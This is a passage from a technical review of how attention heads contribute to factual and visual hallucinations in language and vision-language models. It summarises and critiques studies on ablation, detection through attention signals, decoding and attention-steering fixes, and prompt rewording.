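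One of their comparisons, from 2024, slightly favours this explanation. They repeated the neglected condition in the prompt, which gives the heads another chance to read it. On questions about celebrities, the hallucination rate rose slightly in Llama 2 7B (from 82.7% to 83.3%) and Mistral 7B (from 80.6% to 82.7%), but fell in Llama 2 13B (from 86.1% to 80.8%). This evidence is weak because the heads might have neglected both copies. The GPT-3.5 answer also favours this explanation, since the model used the word "female" immediately after giving Bengio's name.

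Bhatia and colleagues don't settle the question either. They loosely connect the associative pathway with MLP layers and the contextual one with attention, but explicitly don't claim that each pathway is confined to one kind of component.

Training data can also change attention. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on new facts reduced its attention to key entities, while fine-tuning on facts it had already learned increased that attention. Adding a few already learned facts late in training restored the attention patterns and reduced hallucinations. Data and attention can therefore be compatible explanations. But the extra training could also have changed the MLP layers, so this result doesn't show that restoring attention reduced the hallucinations.

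Imbalance also does not explain every hallucination. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compared true and false answers on two sets of questions. Errors on questions that invite common misconceptions involved strong associations that the rest of the network failed to suppress, while errors on plain factual questions reflected a failure to coordinate relevant knowledge.

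Frequency had almost no effect in a recent test of frontier models, including GPT-5.2. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) asked models for the standard codes of medical concepts and found a correlation of only −0.04 between a concept's frequency and the rate of invented codes. The frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, which may not reflect the models' training data. The law also concerns how common a fact is compared with its rival, so a rare concept with no close rival would not necessarily produce more errors.

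## Can a misleading word override what a model sees in an image?

It is often hard to show that a text-only model had the right answer available, because the fact has to come from its training. Models that accept images allow a cleaner test, in which the picture shows the right answer and the prompt includes a wrong word. Asking a neutral question checks whether the model can read the picture.

Most of these vision-language models add an image-processing front end to an ordinary language model. A vision encoder converts the picture into vectors, and a connecting network maps those vectors to tokens that the language model can process alongside words. Of two models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 image tokens per picture and MiniGPT-4 uses 32 (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*). Image and text tokens share one sequence,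 so a softmax attention head divides a total weight of 1 among them.

### Counting objects that are not there

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, gave models prompts that overstated the number of objects in a picture. They tested LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, both from 2024, and Janus-Pro, from 2025, each with about 7 billion parameters. They first asked each model how many objects a picture contained and kept only the pictures for which it answered correctly. They then asked it to describe one to five more objects than the picture contained, such as four waterlilies when there were three.

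When an image had two to four objects, the models usually gave the true count. They repeated the prompt's wrong count in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was off by one. With more than four objects, they repeated the wrong count in up to 80% or 90% of cases, however large the error. One reply described 59 cats in an image that had nine.

The models were also less confident about larger counts. When asked neutrally about pictures of seven objects, they were right only 48% to 56% of the time, so some pictures may have passed the first check through lucky guesses. A wrong number may therefore override the image partly because the model's count is uncertain.

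To find the heads responsible, the researchers ablated one head at a time. They replaced the head's output $H_t$ at every token with its average over all $T$ tokens of the prompt:

$$\tilde{H}_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} H_s$$

An ablated head adds the same vector everywhere, so it can't pass on information from a particular word. In each model, ablating the most influential head changed the answer from the prompted number to the true one in 31% to 49% of cases. The researchers then ablated the top heads together.

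| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ablated | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Gives the prompted number, before | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| Gives the prompted number, after | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| Gives the true count, before | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| Gives the true count, after | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| Gives the true count, random heads ablated | 48.5% | 39.0% | 34.0% |

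Accuracy on the neutral question changed by less than one percentage point in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, and rose by 4.4 points in LLaVA-OneVision. But these heads may have other functions. The correction rate in Qwen2-VL fell from 67% to 3% when the researchers ablated ten heads instead of three.

Many of the heads are in the first layer, including seven of the top ten in LLaVA-OneVision and five in Qwen2-VL. As with the heads that FAITH switches off, ablating these heads may just garble the false detail. The model would then have only the image to rely on.

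Two results count against the simplest version of this explanation. With the heads ablated, the models still copied a sentence from the prompt in 96% to 100% of cases when told to. The same heads mattered when the prompt gave a wrong colour, as in "Describe the purple banana". Ablating them cut the error rate from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. Some of the improvement came from replies that named no colour, which made up 10% to 16% of all replies after the ablation.

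### Heads that drive the error and heads that resist it

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, looked for heads that work against the error as well as heads that contribute to it. They studied five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each misleading question took for granted an object that was not in the picture, and they paired it with a neutral question about the same picture. They measured the wrong answer's advantage as

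$$\mathcal{L} = \log p(\text{wrong object}) - \log p(\text{right object})$$

They then used path patching, a form of activation patching, to copy one head's output from the neutral run into the misleading run. The head's score is the amount by which this reduces the advantage, averaged over 256 examples:

$$I_h = \mathcal{L}(\text{misleading run}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{misleading run with head } h \text{ patched})$$

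If patching a head lowers the advantage from 2 to 1.5, the head scores 0.5 and counts as a driving head. If patching raises the advantage, the score is negative and the head counts as a resisting head, because its original output was reducing the wrong answer's advantage.

Resisting influence is concentrated in fewer heads than driving influence. On average, the top five resisting heads account for 27.2% of all resisting influence, while the top five driving heads account for 14.0% of all driving influence. The total driving score is also larger than the total resisting score in every model, 1.51 times as large on average.

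Jiang and colleagues see this imbalance as one reason the misleading word overrides the image. But we would largely expect a larger driving total from the method itself. The misleading question makes the wrong answer more likely than the neutral question does, so replacing every head's output with its neutral version should remove most of that increase. If the heads' effects roughly add up, the driving scores have to outweigh the resisting ones. The difference in concentration is more informative, because the method does not require it.

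Ablation confirmed that the driving heads contribute to the errors. The table shows how often each model followed the false premise.

| Model | Driving heads ablated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30 | 28.8% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 30 | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 50 | 44.4% | 22.4% |
| InternVL3 8B | 47 | 69.0% | 42.9% |
| LLaVA 7B | 64 | 86.4% | 66.1% |

Ablating random heads had little effect, and ablating the resisting heads made the errors more common in all five models. When the researchers ablated equal numbers of driving and resisting heads, the error rate often returned to about its original level or exceeded it. Evidently, a few strong resisting heads can offset many weaker driving heads.

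Ablating the driving heads also reduced errors about objects' attributes, by 7 to 32 percentage points, and about relations between objects, by 3 to 20 points, so their effect is not limited to missing objects. Many errors remained, however, whereas ablating three to ten heads almost eliminated errors in the counting experiment, perhaps because copying a number depends on fewer heads than accepting that an object exists.

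The studies also disagree about where the heads are. Jiang and colleagues found both groups mainly in the middle and later layers. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which corrupted the image instead of the prompt, linked hallucination to early layers and both ends of the network. It linked use of the image to middle and later layers. Early heads might process the misleading word and later heads might pass that information to the answer, but testing this would require tracing both steps in the same model.

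### Do these heads favour text out of habit?

In an earlier study, *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) suggested that some attention heads cause hallucinations because they still behave as they did before the model could process images. They asked LLaVA-1.5 7B to describe pictures, then ablated each head to see how much it contributed to naming objects that were not there. The 20 heads that contributed most gave text 4.75 times as much attention as the image, compared with 1.35 times for the 20 heads at the other end of the ranking.

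In 2026, Sun and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the same model. The ratio was 5.1 for the 20 heads most involved in hallucination, 2.4 for an average head and 1.5 for the least involved. They also compared the heads' attention patterns with those of Vicuna 7B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the similarity was 0.81 for the most involved heads and 0.69 for the least involved. They hypothesize that the imbalance is inherited from Vicuna.

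The gap between 0.81 and 0.69 is modest. Yang and colleagues got better evidence by repeating the training that taught the model to use images and tracking how the heads changed. The attention patterns of the three heads most involved in hallucination changed noticeably more slowly than those of the three least involved. This supports the idea that, at least in this model, the heads most involved in hallucination kept some of their behavior from before that training.

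These experiments don't show that the habit explains why models accept a wrong word from the user. No one misled the model in them, and much of the text that the heads favoured was the description the model had written so far. The ratios also measure attention weights, not contributions to the output.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, cast further doubt on the idea that text and image simply compete. For each head in LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B, they measured how it divided its attention between the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own earlier words. They defined a head's role as its average division of attention on correct words. On hallucinated words, heads departed from their roles in consistent ways, and certain heads departed more than others. The 10% of heads that departed most in one half of the data accounted for 21% to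 33% of the total departure in the other half, compared with 10% to 12% expected by chance.

However, these departures varied in direction, with hallucination accompanying less attention to the image in some heads and tasks and more in others. When the researchers sorted LLaVA-1.5's hallucinated words into three groups, one group had unusually high attention to the image. Because they didn't intervene on the heads, they acknowledge that a departure could be a cause of the error, a result of it or an incomplete correction for it.

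### Can the text win without getting more weight?

A model might follow the text because the text is clearer, even if it gives the image more weight. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated these explanations by asking four models questions with a passage alone, a picture alone or both. They predicted the model's preference for the text's answer when it had both as

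$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the strength of the evidence from the text and the image, $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights the model gives them, and $\pi_0$ is the model's preference without either kind of evidence. Positive values support the text's answer. Suppose the text evidence is 4, the image evidence is −2, and the model has no prior preference. If the model gives the text a weight of 1 and the image a weight of 1.5, the total is $4 - 3 = 1$, so it still follows the text.

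The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in preferences in three models and 69% in the fourth, including for new combinations of blurred pictures and scrambled passages. A rule that always followed the more confident source explained only 45% to 61%. The models therefore seem to blend the two sources, which fits the counting result that a wrong number has more effect when the model is less sure of the true one. These experiments measured only answers, so they don't show how attention heads blend the sources.

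A model can also contradict an image when image and text tokens don't compete for attention weight. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, gave eleven models pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Llama 3.2 11B reads images through separate attention layers, so its image and text tokens never share a softmax. It favoured the image's answer in 74.5% of cases, almost the same as the 73.4% for LLaVA-1.5, where the tokens do share one. The wrong answers came from the models' expectations, not from a word in the prompt, but the result suggests that this kind of error doesn't require direct competition for attention weight.

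Models can also follow the image when the question asks for something else. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five models a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry *usually* is. The models gave the usual colour in only 18% to 56% of such cases, apparently because they often reported the colour in the picture instead. The correct answers depended on 2.5% to 4.8% of attention heads, and ablating the heads changed 68% to 96% of these correct answers to the colour in the picture.

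### What carries over to text-only models

The heads that copy a wrong number probably come from the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders but the same language model, Qwen2, and they share five of their top ten heads, including the top two. Rudman and colleagues didn't test Qwen2 itself, so the next step would be to ablate the shared heads in Qwen2 and see whether it becomes less likely to accept a false number in a text-only question.

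The heads that support the right answer may transfer less well, because some of them probably read the image. Vankadaru and DuTell found that certain heads move evidence from a picture to the answer whether or not the picture is surprising, so they seem to be ordinary image-reading heads. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026), the head in Qwen3-VL 8B that attended most to a relevant image ranked 118th at finding a number in a long text, and no head ranked in the top ten on both tasks. The tasks were not closely matched, so the comparison is only suggestive.

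Another difference is that attention heads in these experiments can read the right answer directly from the image tokens, whereas a text-only model usually has to recall it. A closer text-only equivalent would be a passage that gives Jack London's birthplace as San Francisco, followed by a question with the false premise that he was born in England.

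## Can attention be used to detect or prevent these errors?

SAT Probe predicts some wrong answers from attention weights, but someone must first identify the words the model should attend to. Attention divergence, which van Dijk introduced in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026), measures only how concentrated each head's attention is, so it doesn't require anyone to identify those words.

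### Detecting errors from concentrated attention

Attention divergence compares a head's weights $A_j$ with an even spread over the $T$ tokens it can read:

$$D = \sum_{j} A_j \log\frac{A_j}{1/T}$$

$D$ is 0 if every token gets the same weight and $\log T$ if one token gets everything. For the toy head that gave "London" 84%, "Jack" 11% and "novelist" 4%, $D$ is 0.57 out of a possible 1.10. It would still be 0.57 if "London" and "novelist" swapped weights, so $D$ can't show whether the head attended to the right word.

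The method has three steps:

1. While the model writes its answer, calculate $D$ for every head at every new token.
2. Average the values over the answer, which leaves one number per head.
3. Train a logistic regression on these numbers, using answers already marked right or wrong. The training penalises large coefficients in a way that sets many of them to zero, so the classifier relies on a small selection of heads.

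The table shows AUROC scores for three small chat models.

| Questions | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

On HotpotQA with Mistral 7B, attention divergence beat nine other methods, whose scores van Dijk took from an earlier paper. The best of the nine, which also uses attention, scored 0.71, and two well-known methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree scored 0.70. Attention divergence has an advantage over these two because it learns from labelled answers and they don't. A classifier trained on the model's internal vectors is a fairer comparison, and it did slightly better than attention divergence on TriviaQA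 with Llama (0.850 against 0.835). Attention divergence did clearly better on TruthfulQA, but that test used only 216 questions.

The signal seems to be spread over many heads. When van Dijk removed the 50 most influential heads from the classifier's inputs, its AUROC on TriviaQA rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. The classifier also picked different heads for different datasets, and it picked no head in all three model families. However, van Dijk counted a head as shared only if it had the same layer and head number in each model. Those numbers are arbitrary, so heads with the same function in all three models could have been missed.

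Wrong answers had more cases of extremely concentrated attention. Van Dijk suggests that such attention falls on misleading tokens, but a head that puts most of its weight on the start-of-sequence token also counts as highly concentrated. The evidence that the signal peaks at names is also weak. Names made up 73% of the 1% of words with the highest divergence, but that 1% is only about 15 words, and names made up 67% of the whole sample.

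### Did the answer come from the documents or from memory?

Many chatbots search for documents and answer from them, but they can still contradict an accurate document. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025) tried to detect these contradictions in chat versions of Llama 2 by measuring separately how much a model uses the documents and how much it uses stored knowledge.

1. For each attention head, find the 10% of document tokens it attends to most. Average their final-layer vectors and measure how similar the result is to the vector for the word being written. This is the external context score, $E$.
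2. For each MLP layer, apply the logit lens before and after the layer and measure how much the predicted probabilities change. This is the parametric knowledge score, $P$.
3. Combine the scores for a set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads that tend to copy and a set $\mathcal{F}$ of late MLP layers:

$$H = \alpha\sum_{l \in \mathcal{F}} P^{\,l} - \beta\sum_{(l,h) \in \mathcal{A}} E^{\,l,h}$$

A high $H$ suggests a hallucination. In a faster version, the method compares whole passages instead of single tokens.

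ReDeEP's passage version had the highest AUROC in all four comparisons with existing detectors. On RAGTruth, a large set of answers labelled by people, it beat the best rival only narrowly (0.746 against 0.729 for the 7B model, and 0.824 against 0.809 for the 13B model). On a smaller dataset it led by 0.08 and 0.12. But in the HotpotQA comparison that van Dijk quotes, ReDeEP scored 0.49 with Mistral 7B, which is no better than guessing. Its choice of heads and layers may not transfer well to other models and tasks.

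The external context score also measures more than attention. In Llama 2 7B, it was higher for truthful answers in 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. That many heads are unlikely to have failed at once. A simpler explanation is that a hallucinated word differs from the document by definition, which lowers its similarity to whatever the heads attended to. Sun, Zang and colleagues conclude that the model more often loses information its heads have retrieved than fails to attend to it.

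They also built a repair method called AARF. When $H$ passes a threshold, AARF multiplies the output of the copying heads by a number above 1 and the output of the late MLP layers by a number below 1. GPT-4o then judged which version of each answer was more truthful. On 450 RAGTruth examples with Llama 2 7B, AARF won 155, tied 185 and lost 110. With Llama 3 8B, it won 170 and lost 97. The gains are modest, and the many losses suggest that the adjustment often makes answers less truthful. GPT-4o judged only truthfulness, so we don't know whether AARF made the answers worse in other ways.

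### Reweighting the heads during generation

CoFact, a method from Li, Wang and colleagues, in *CoFact*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the observation that many heads in a layer attend to the same tokens. It adjusts the heads at every new token:

1. Measure each head's contribution by how much the layer's output changes without it.
2. Measure its redundancy as the average similarity between its attention pattern and those of the other heads in the layer.
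3. Subtract redundancy from contribution, each multiplied by a constant, and use softmax to turn the results into weights that add up to 1.
4. Add up the heads' outputs in proportion to these weights.

Across six models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose by between 3.8 and 18.4 percentage points. A control experiment on Llama 2 7B makes the largest gain harder to interpret:

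| Heads | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.4% | 90.2% |
| All weighted equally | 64.4% | 67.3% |
| CoFact | 67.8% | 93.7% |

An ordinary layer already treats its heads equally. If the equal weights add up to 1, as CoFact's do, their main effect is to shrink the layer's total attention output. This crude change produced 15 of the 18 points, but the answers became much less informative. CoFact's main advantage over equal weights is that its answers stayed informative.

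Gains on ordinary factual questions were small. In Llama 3 8B, the share of truthful answers rose from 64.0% to 65.3% on TriviaQA and from 57.8% to 59.9% on questions from a search engine. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, so CoFact may help a model avoid misconceptions more than it helps with recall. The measured losses were also small. In one Mistral model, multiple-choice accuracy fell by 0.5 points and informativeness by 0.7. CoFact needs every head's full attention pattern, which commonly used fast attention software avoids storing.

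### Making some heads worse and subtracting the result

HICD (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) degrades attention heads to produce a worse version of the model, then steers away from that version's answers. CoDA works in a similar way but masks a word in the prompt instead.

1. Take questions from the task and pair each one with its right answer and with wrong answers. For each head, measure how sensitive the model's loss is to that head's output in both cases.
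2. Combine the two measurements into a score and select the highest-scoring heads, often a few dozen.
3. Run the model a second time with these heads spreading their attention evenly over all the tokens they can read.
4. Choose the next token by comparing the two runs:

$$\text{score}(y) = (1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{original}}(y) - \alpha \log p_{\text{degraded}}(y)$$

As a made-up example, suppose the original model gives "England" a 50% probability and "San Francisco" 40% as Jack London's birthplace, and the degraded model gives them 60% and 10%. With $\alpha = 1$, the score is the logarithm of the first probability squared divided by the second. The ratio inside the logarithm is 0.42 for "England" and 1.6 for "San Francisco", so the answer changes to "San Francisco". The method works only if the heads that were degraded had been raising the right answer's probability relative to the wrong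 one's.

The table shows accuracy for the first Llama 7B, a 2023 model. It also includes context-aware decoding, an older method that makes the second run worse by leaving out the supporting text.

| Test | Original | Context-aware decoding | HICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 77.6% | – | 84.2% |
| Reading comprehension (RACE, high school) | 43.4% | 45.2% | 46.7% |
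| Science questions with a supporting fact (OpenBookQA) | 51.4% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| Passages with swapped names (NQ-Swap) | 56.3% | 68.2% | 69.6% |

The test with swapped names is the closest of these to the errors in question, and HICD gained 13 points on it. But context-aware decoding, which removes the passage and doesn't require choosing heads, gained 12. In Llama 3 8B, the two methods scored 72.6% and 72.5%. In Llama 2 7B, context-aware decoding was slightly better on RACE and OpenBookQA. Targeting particular heads therefore adds little when there is a passage to remove. It may be more useful when there isn't one, as on HellaSwag.

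HICD is less reliable for facts the model has to recall. It lowered Llama 2 7B's score on one TruthfulQA measure, the share of questions on which the model ranks the best answer first, from 28.5% to 24.0%. It also requires a second run of the model for each token, and the heads need to suit the task. With heads chosen on other tasks, HellaSwag accuracy was between 80.4% and 83.4%, still above the original. On a test of completing news articles, heads from other tasks gave 57.1% to 58.9%, about the same as the original 58.4%.

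*Beyond Logits* (2026), a later method for models that describe images, subtracts attention patterns instead of output scores. The paper also shows that degrading a model does more than push its attention towards irrelevant things. Added noise reduced attention at about 32% of image positions, often where the image held useful detail, so the method treats those positions differently from the rest.

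### Raising attention to words the user marks

With attention steering, the user marks the important words and software makes the model attend to them more. PASTA, an early version from 2023, increases the attention weights of marked words after the model has calculated them. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, proposed a faster method called SEKA, which changes the keys beforehand:

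1. Collect the key vectors for the same words when a question makes them relevant and when it makes them irrelevant.
2. For each head, find the directions most associated with relevance. These define a matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of a key lying along them.
3. Select the heads whose keys change most with relevance.
4. In those heads, strengthen the keys of the marked words by an amount $g$:

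$$k_j' = k_j + g\,P k_j$$

(The full method adds a second, similar term for the directions least associated with relevance.) Strengthening a key this way adds $q_i \cdot (g P k_j)/\sqrt{d_k}$ to a marked word's score.

One test gave models an old fact, then a new fact that contradicts it, and marked the new one. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer. In the second column, the only marking is a pair of double asterisks around the new fact in the prompt.

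| Model | Unmarked | Asterisks only | PASTA | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 45.0% | 57.7% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 39.0% | 56.2% | 92.7% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.6% | 45.5% | 76.8% | 98.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 57.6% | 78.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.3% | 48.7% | 68.3% | 98.9% |

These results show that raising attention to a phrase can change the answer almost every time, but the marked phrase contained the answer. Someone asking where Jack London was born would mark "novelist", which helps only if the model can use that word to find the right birthplace. Marking a false detail would presumably make that error worse.

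In some models, the learned directions also matter less than one might expect. With random directions in the selected heads, Qwen3 4B still preferred the new answer 95.0% of the time, although Gemma 3 12B did so only 63.1% of the time. Selecting the heads is important. When Li, Niu and colleagues used random directions in every head, Qwen3 4B's score for rewriting pronouns fell from 90.5% to 37.0%.

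Another test put the answer in one of 30 passages. Models tend to miss answers near the middle, but steering attention towards passages 5 to 25 made the model better at finding answers there. Steering towards all 30 could make it slightly worse at finding answers in the middle. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, because raising every attention score by the same amount leaves the softmax weights unchanged.

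SEKA added 0.03 seconds to an average run of 0.55 seconds, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds. PASTA also used 23 GB more memory when running ten prompts at a time. Both methods need access to the model's internals.

### Building models that attend less to irrelevant words

All the methods so far adjust a finished model. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Transformer*, changed attention itself. Each head calculates two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other:

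$$\text{output} = \Big(\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{Q_1K_1^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\Big) - \lambda\,\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{Q_2K_2^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\Big)\Big)V$$

The model learns $\lambda$ along with everything else. The idea is that irrelevant words get similar weights in both sets, so they cancel. Suppose the first set gives "London" 50%, "novelist" 30% and all other words 20%, while the second gives them 55%, 5% and 40%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the results are 22.5%, 27.5% and 0%, and "novelist" comes out ahead. (These numbers are invented as well, and nothing guarantees that training would make the second set favour "London".)

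The researchers trained ordinary and differential models in the same way, each with about 3 billion parameters. In one test, the text contained several sentences that each assigned a number to a city, and the model had to give the numbers for particular cities. With six such sentences and two cities to look up, the differential model was right 85% of the time and the ordinary one 55%. When the answer was at the end of the text, it received 0.40 of the differential model's attention and 0.09 of the ordinary model's.

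They also tested whether the models stayed faithful to a supplied text, using three sets of summaries and three sets of questions. The differential model was free of hallucination more often on all six, averaging 46% against the standard model's 35%. Each set had only 100 examples, and GPT-4o judged the outputs, but chance is an unlikely explanation for an improvement on all six. The test doesn't cover facts a model has to recall, and the researchers say only that better focus "possibly" explains the improvement.

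Subtraction seems to help only when combined with a step that rescales each head's output. Without the rescaling, a 1.4-billion-parameter differential model had a higher loss than an ordinary one (3.122 against 3.087). *Differential Transformer* attributes this to unstable training, while *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the two results as nearly identical. Adding the rescaling to an ordinary model hardly helped either.

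The design also requires training a new model. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) notes that it uses significantly more computation and peak memory in practice, despite having the same number of parameters. In *Differential Transformer V2* (2026), Ye, Dong and colleagues acknowledged that the first version could be slow at generating text, and they removed the rescaling step because it could make large training runs unstable. The second version doubles the number of queries but shares keys and values between the two sets of weights, which lets it generate text as fast as an ordinary transformer. The researchers were still training it on trillions of tokens when they described it in January 2026, so they couldn't yet say whether it hallucinates less.

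*Integral Transformer* (2025) treats irrelevant attention as random fluctuation in the scores, so it averages several sets of scores before the softmax instead of subtracting one set of attention weights from another.

### What a user can do by rewording the prompt

Most chatbot users can't access the model's attention heads, so they can change only the prompt. They also can't count on the model to ask what they mean. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification.

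Marking text with asterisks is the simplest option. It had some effect in every model in the table above, though far less than SEKA, and it can be enough for an easier task. When the prompt stated a person's occupation and then gave a longer career history, Qwen3 14B named the occupation correctly 85.2% of the time without marks, 90.9% with asterisks and 90.3% with SEKA.

Adding a word that specifies what kind of thing a name refers to seems to work better. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) tested models on names that a company shares with something else, such as an animal, a fruit or a place. It compared prompts like "Provide the founding year of Apple" with "Provide the founding year of company Apple". With the extra word, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 99% for the meaning that models already preferred. That figure doesn't measure how much the word helps with the less familiar meaning, which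 is harder and matters for the Champaign in Ohio.

*Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?* (2024) found similar benefits with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Rewording an ambiguous question brought the answers closer to the correct ones, and adding context worked better than the other kind of rewording tested. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on ambiguous questions slightly reduced the similarity between its answers and the correct ones, from 0.643 to 0.626.

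There is some reason to expect that rewording a prompt can act like a change inside the model. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) works out the conditions under which altering an existing token's vector gives an attention head the same output as adding a token to the prompt. Adding "novelist" might therefore have some of the same effect as attention steering, and it also supplies information that steering can't.

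However, the description has to be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) automatically added details about places to news articles before ChatGPT decided where each story was set. The share of articles in which ChatGPT put the same city in more than one state was 3.10% without the details and 3.18% with them. One reason the details didn't help is that the software chose the most populous place with a given name. In one case, it added details about Henderson, Nevada, to an article about somewhere else. This is the same mistake as choosing the more familiar Champaign, but the software made it before the model had read anything. A user who knows which place they mean can avoid this mistake.

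Some developers now routinely add descriptions to names. *MTA-Agent* (2026) describes a way of creating questions and answers through a series of searches. When the answer at one step is "Birmingham", GPT-5.1 expands it to "Birmingham, city in Alabama" for the next search, while the recorded answer stays "Birmingham". GPT-5.1 takes the description from the text that supports the answer, which is safer than picking the largest city. In a chatbot prompt, the description may work better before the name, because the model can then use "novelist" when it processes "London". Asking the same questions with the description in each position would show whether the order matters in practice.

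Users can also remove text that competes with the right answer. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked five small models for the code. Qwen2.5 1.5B remained at least 96% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when similar sentences about codes filled the same space. Across all five models, the share of attention left on the right sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the right answer's loss of probability, while text length explained at most 8%.

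Most of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river. Nothing marked the original code as correct, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. Accuracy stayed at 97% or above in texts of up to about 2,000 tokens that had similar sentences but no direct contradiction. If this holds for ordinary prompts, deleting a sentence that gives Jack London the wrong birthplace would help more than deleting a stray sentence about the city of London.

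## Is misdirected attention the cause, or is the knowledge missing?

If a model gives England as Jack London's birthplace, it may never have learned the correct answer, or it may have retrieved "San Francisco" and then failed to select it. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to count how often each happens.

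### Facts not retrieved and facts not selected

Yu and colleagues collected about 80,000 fill-in questions, such as "The capital city of France is", and tested a chat version of Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. When a model got a question wrong, they looked for the right answer at the last token of the subject, by applying the logit lens to the output of each MLP layer there. They counted the fact as retrieved if

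$$\min_{\ell}\ \text{rank}_{\ell}(o) \le 0.01\,|V|$$

where $\text{rank}_{\ell}(o)$ is the right answer's rank at layer $\ell$ and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In other words, the answer had to be in the top 1% in at least one layer, which means the top 320 tokens for Llama 2 and the top 502 for the other two models. If the answer met this test but the model still got the question wrong, they concluded that later attention heads had failed to select it.

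| | Llama 2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors where the fact was not retrieved | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors where the fact was retrieved but not selected | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Taken at face value, these figures are strong evidence that missing knowledge is not the main cause of errors in Llama 2 and Pythia. In most of their errors, the right answer was apparently available, but the model gave a different one.

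### How far do the shares depend on the 1% rule?

The shares of selection and retrieval errors depend heavily on the rule used to classify them. A stricter cut-off can only turn selection errors into retrieval errors, and a looser one can only do the reverse. Yu and colleagues chose 1% because the right answer passes this test in the vast majority of questions the models get right. That is a sensible check, but it doesn't show how often an answer passes by accident.

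Accidental passes could be common, because a token needs to reach the top 1% in only one layer. If its rank were random and independent in each of 32 layers, it would do so about 28% of the time. Real layers are not independent, which lowers this figure. But many of the answers are probably countries, cities or languages, which may rank fairly high for almost any person or place, as "Thailand" did for Sukarno in GPT-2 XL. Measuring how often a *wrong* country passes the test would give a useful baseline.

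The rule can also miss facts that a model has stored. The correct answers that Geva and colleagues traced in GPT-2 XL ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's last token. That figure is for the residual stream rather than the MLP outputs, so it isn't directly comparable, but a poor rank doesn't prove that a fact is absent.

The GPT-J result is another reason for caution. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has less general knowledge than the other models, yet it answered slightly more questions correctly than Pythia did. The logit lens may work less well on GPT-J. The comparison is also rough, because the researchers dropped different questions for each model.

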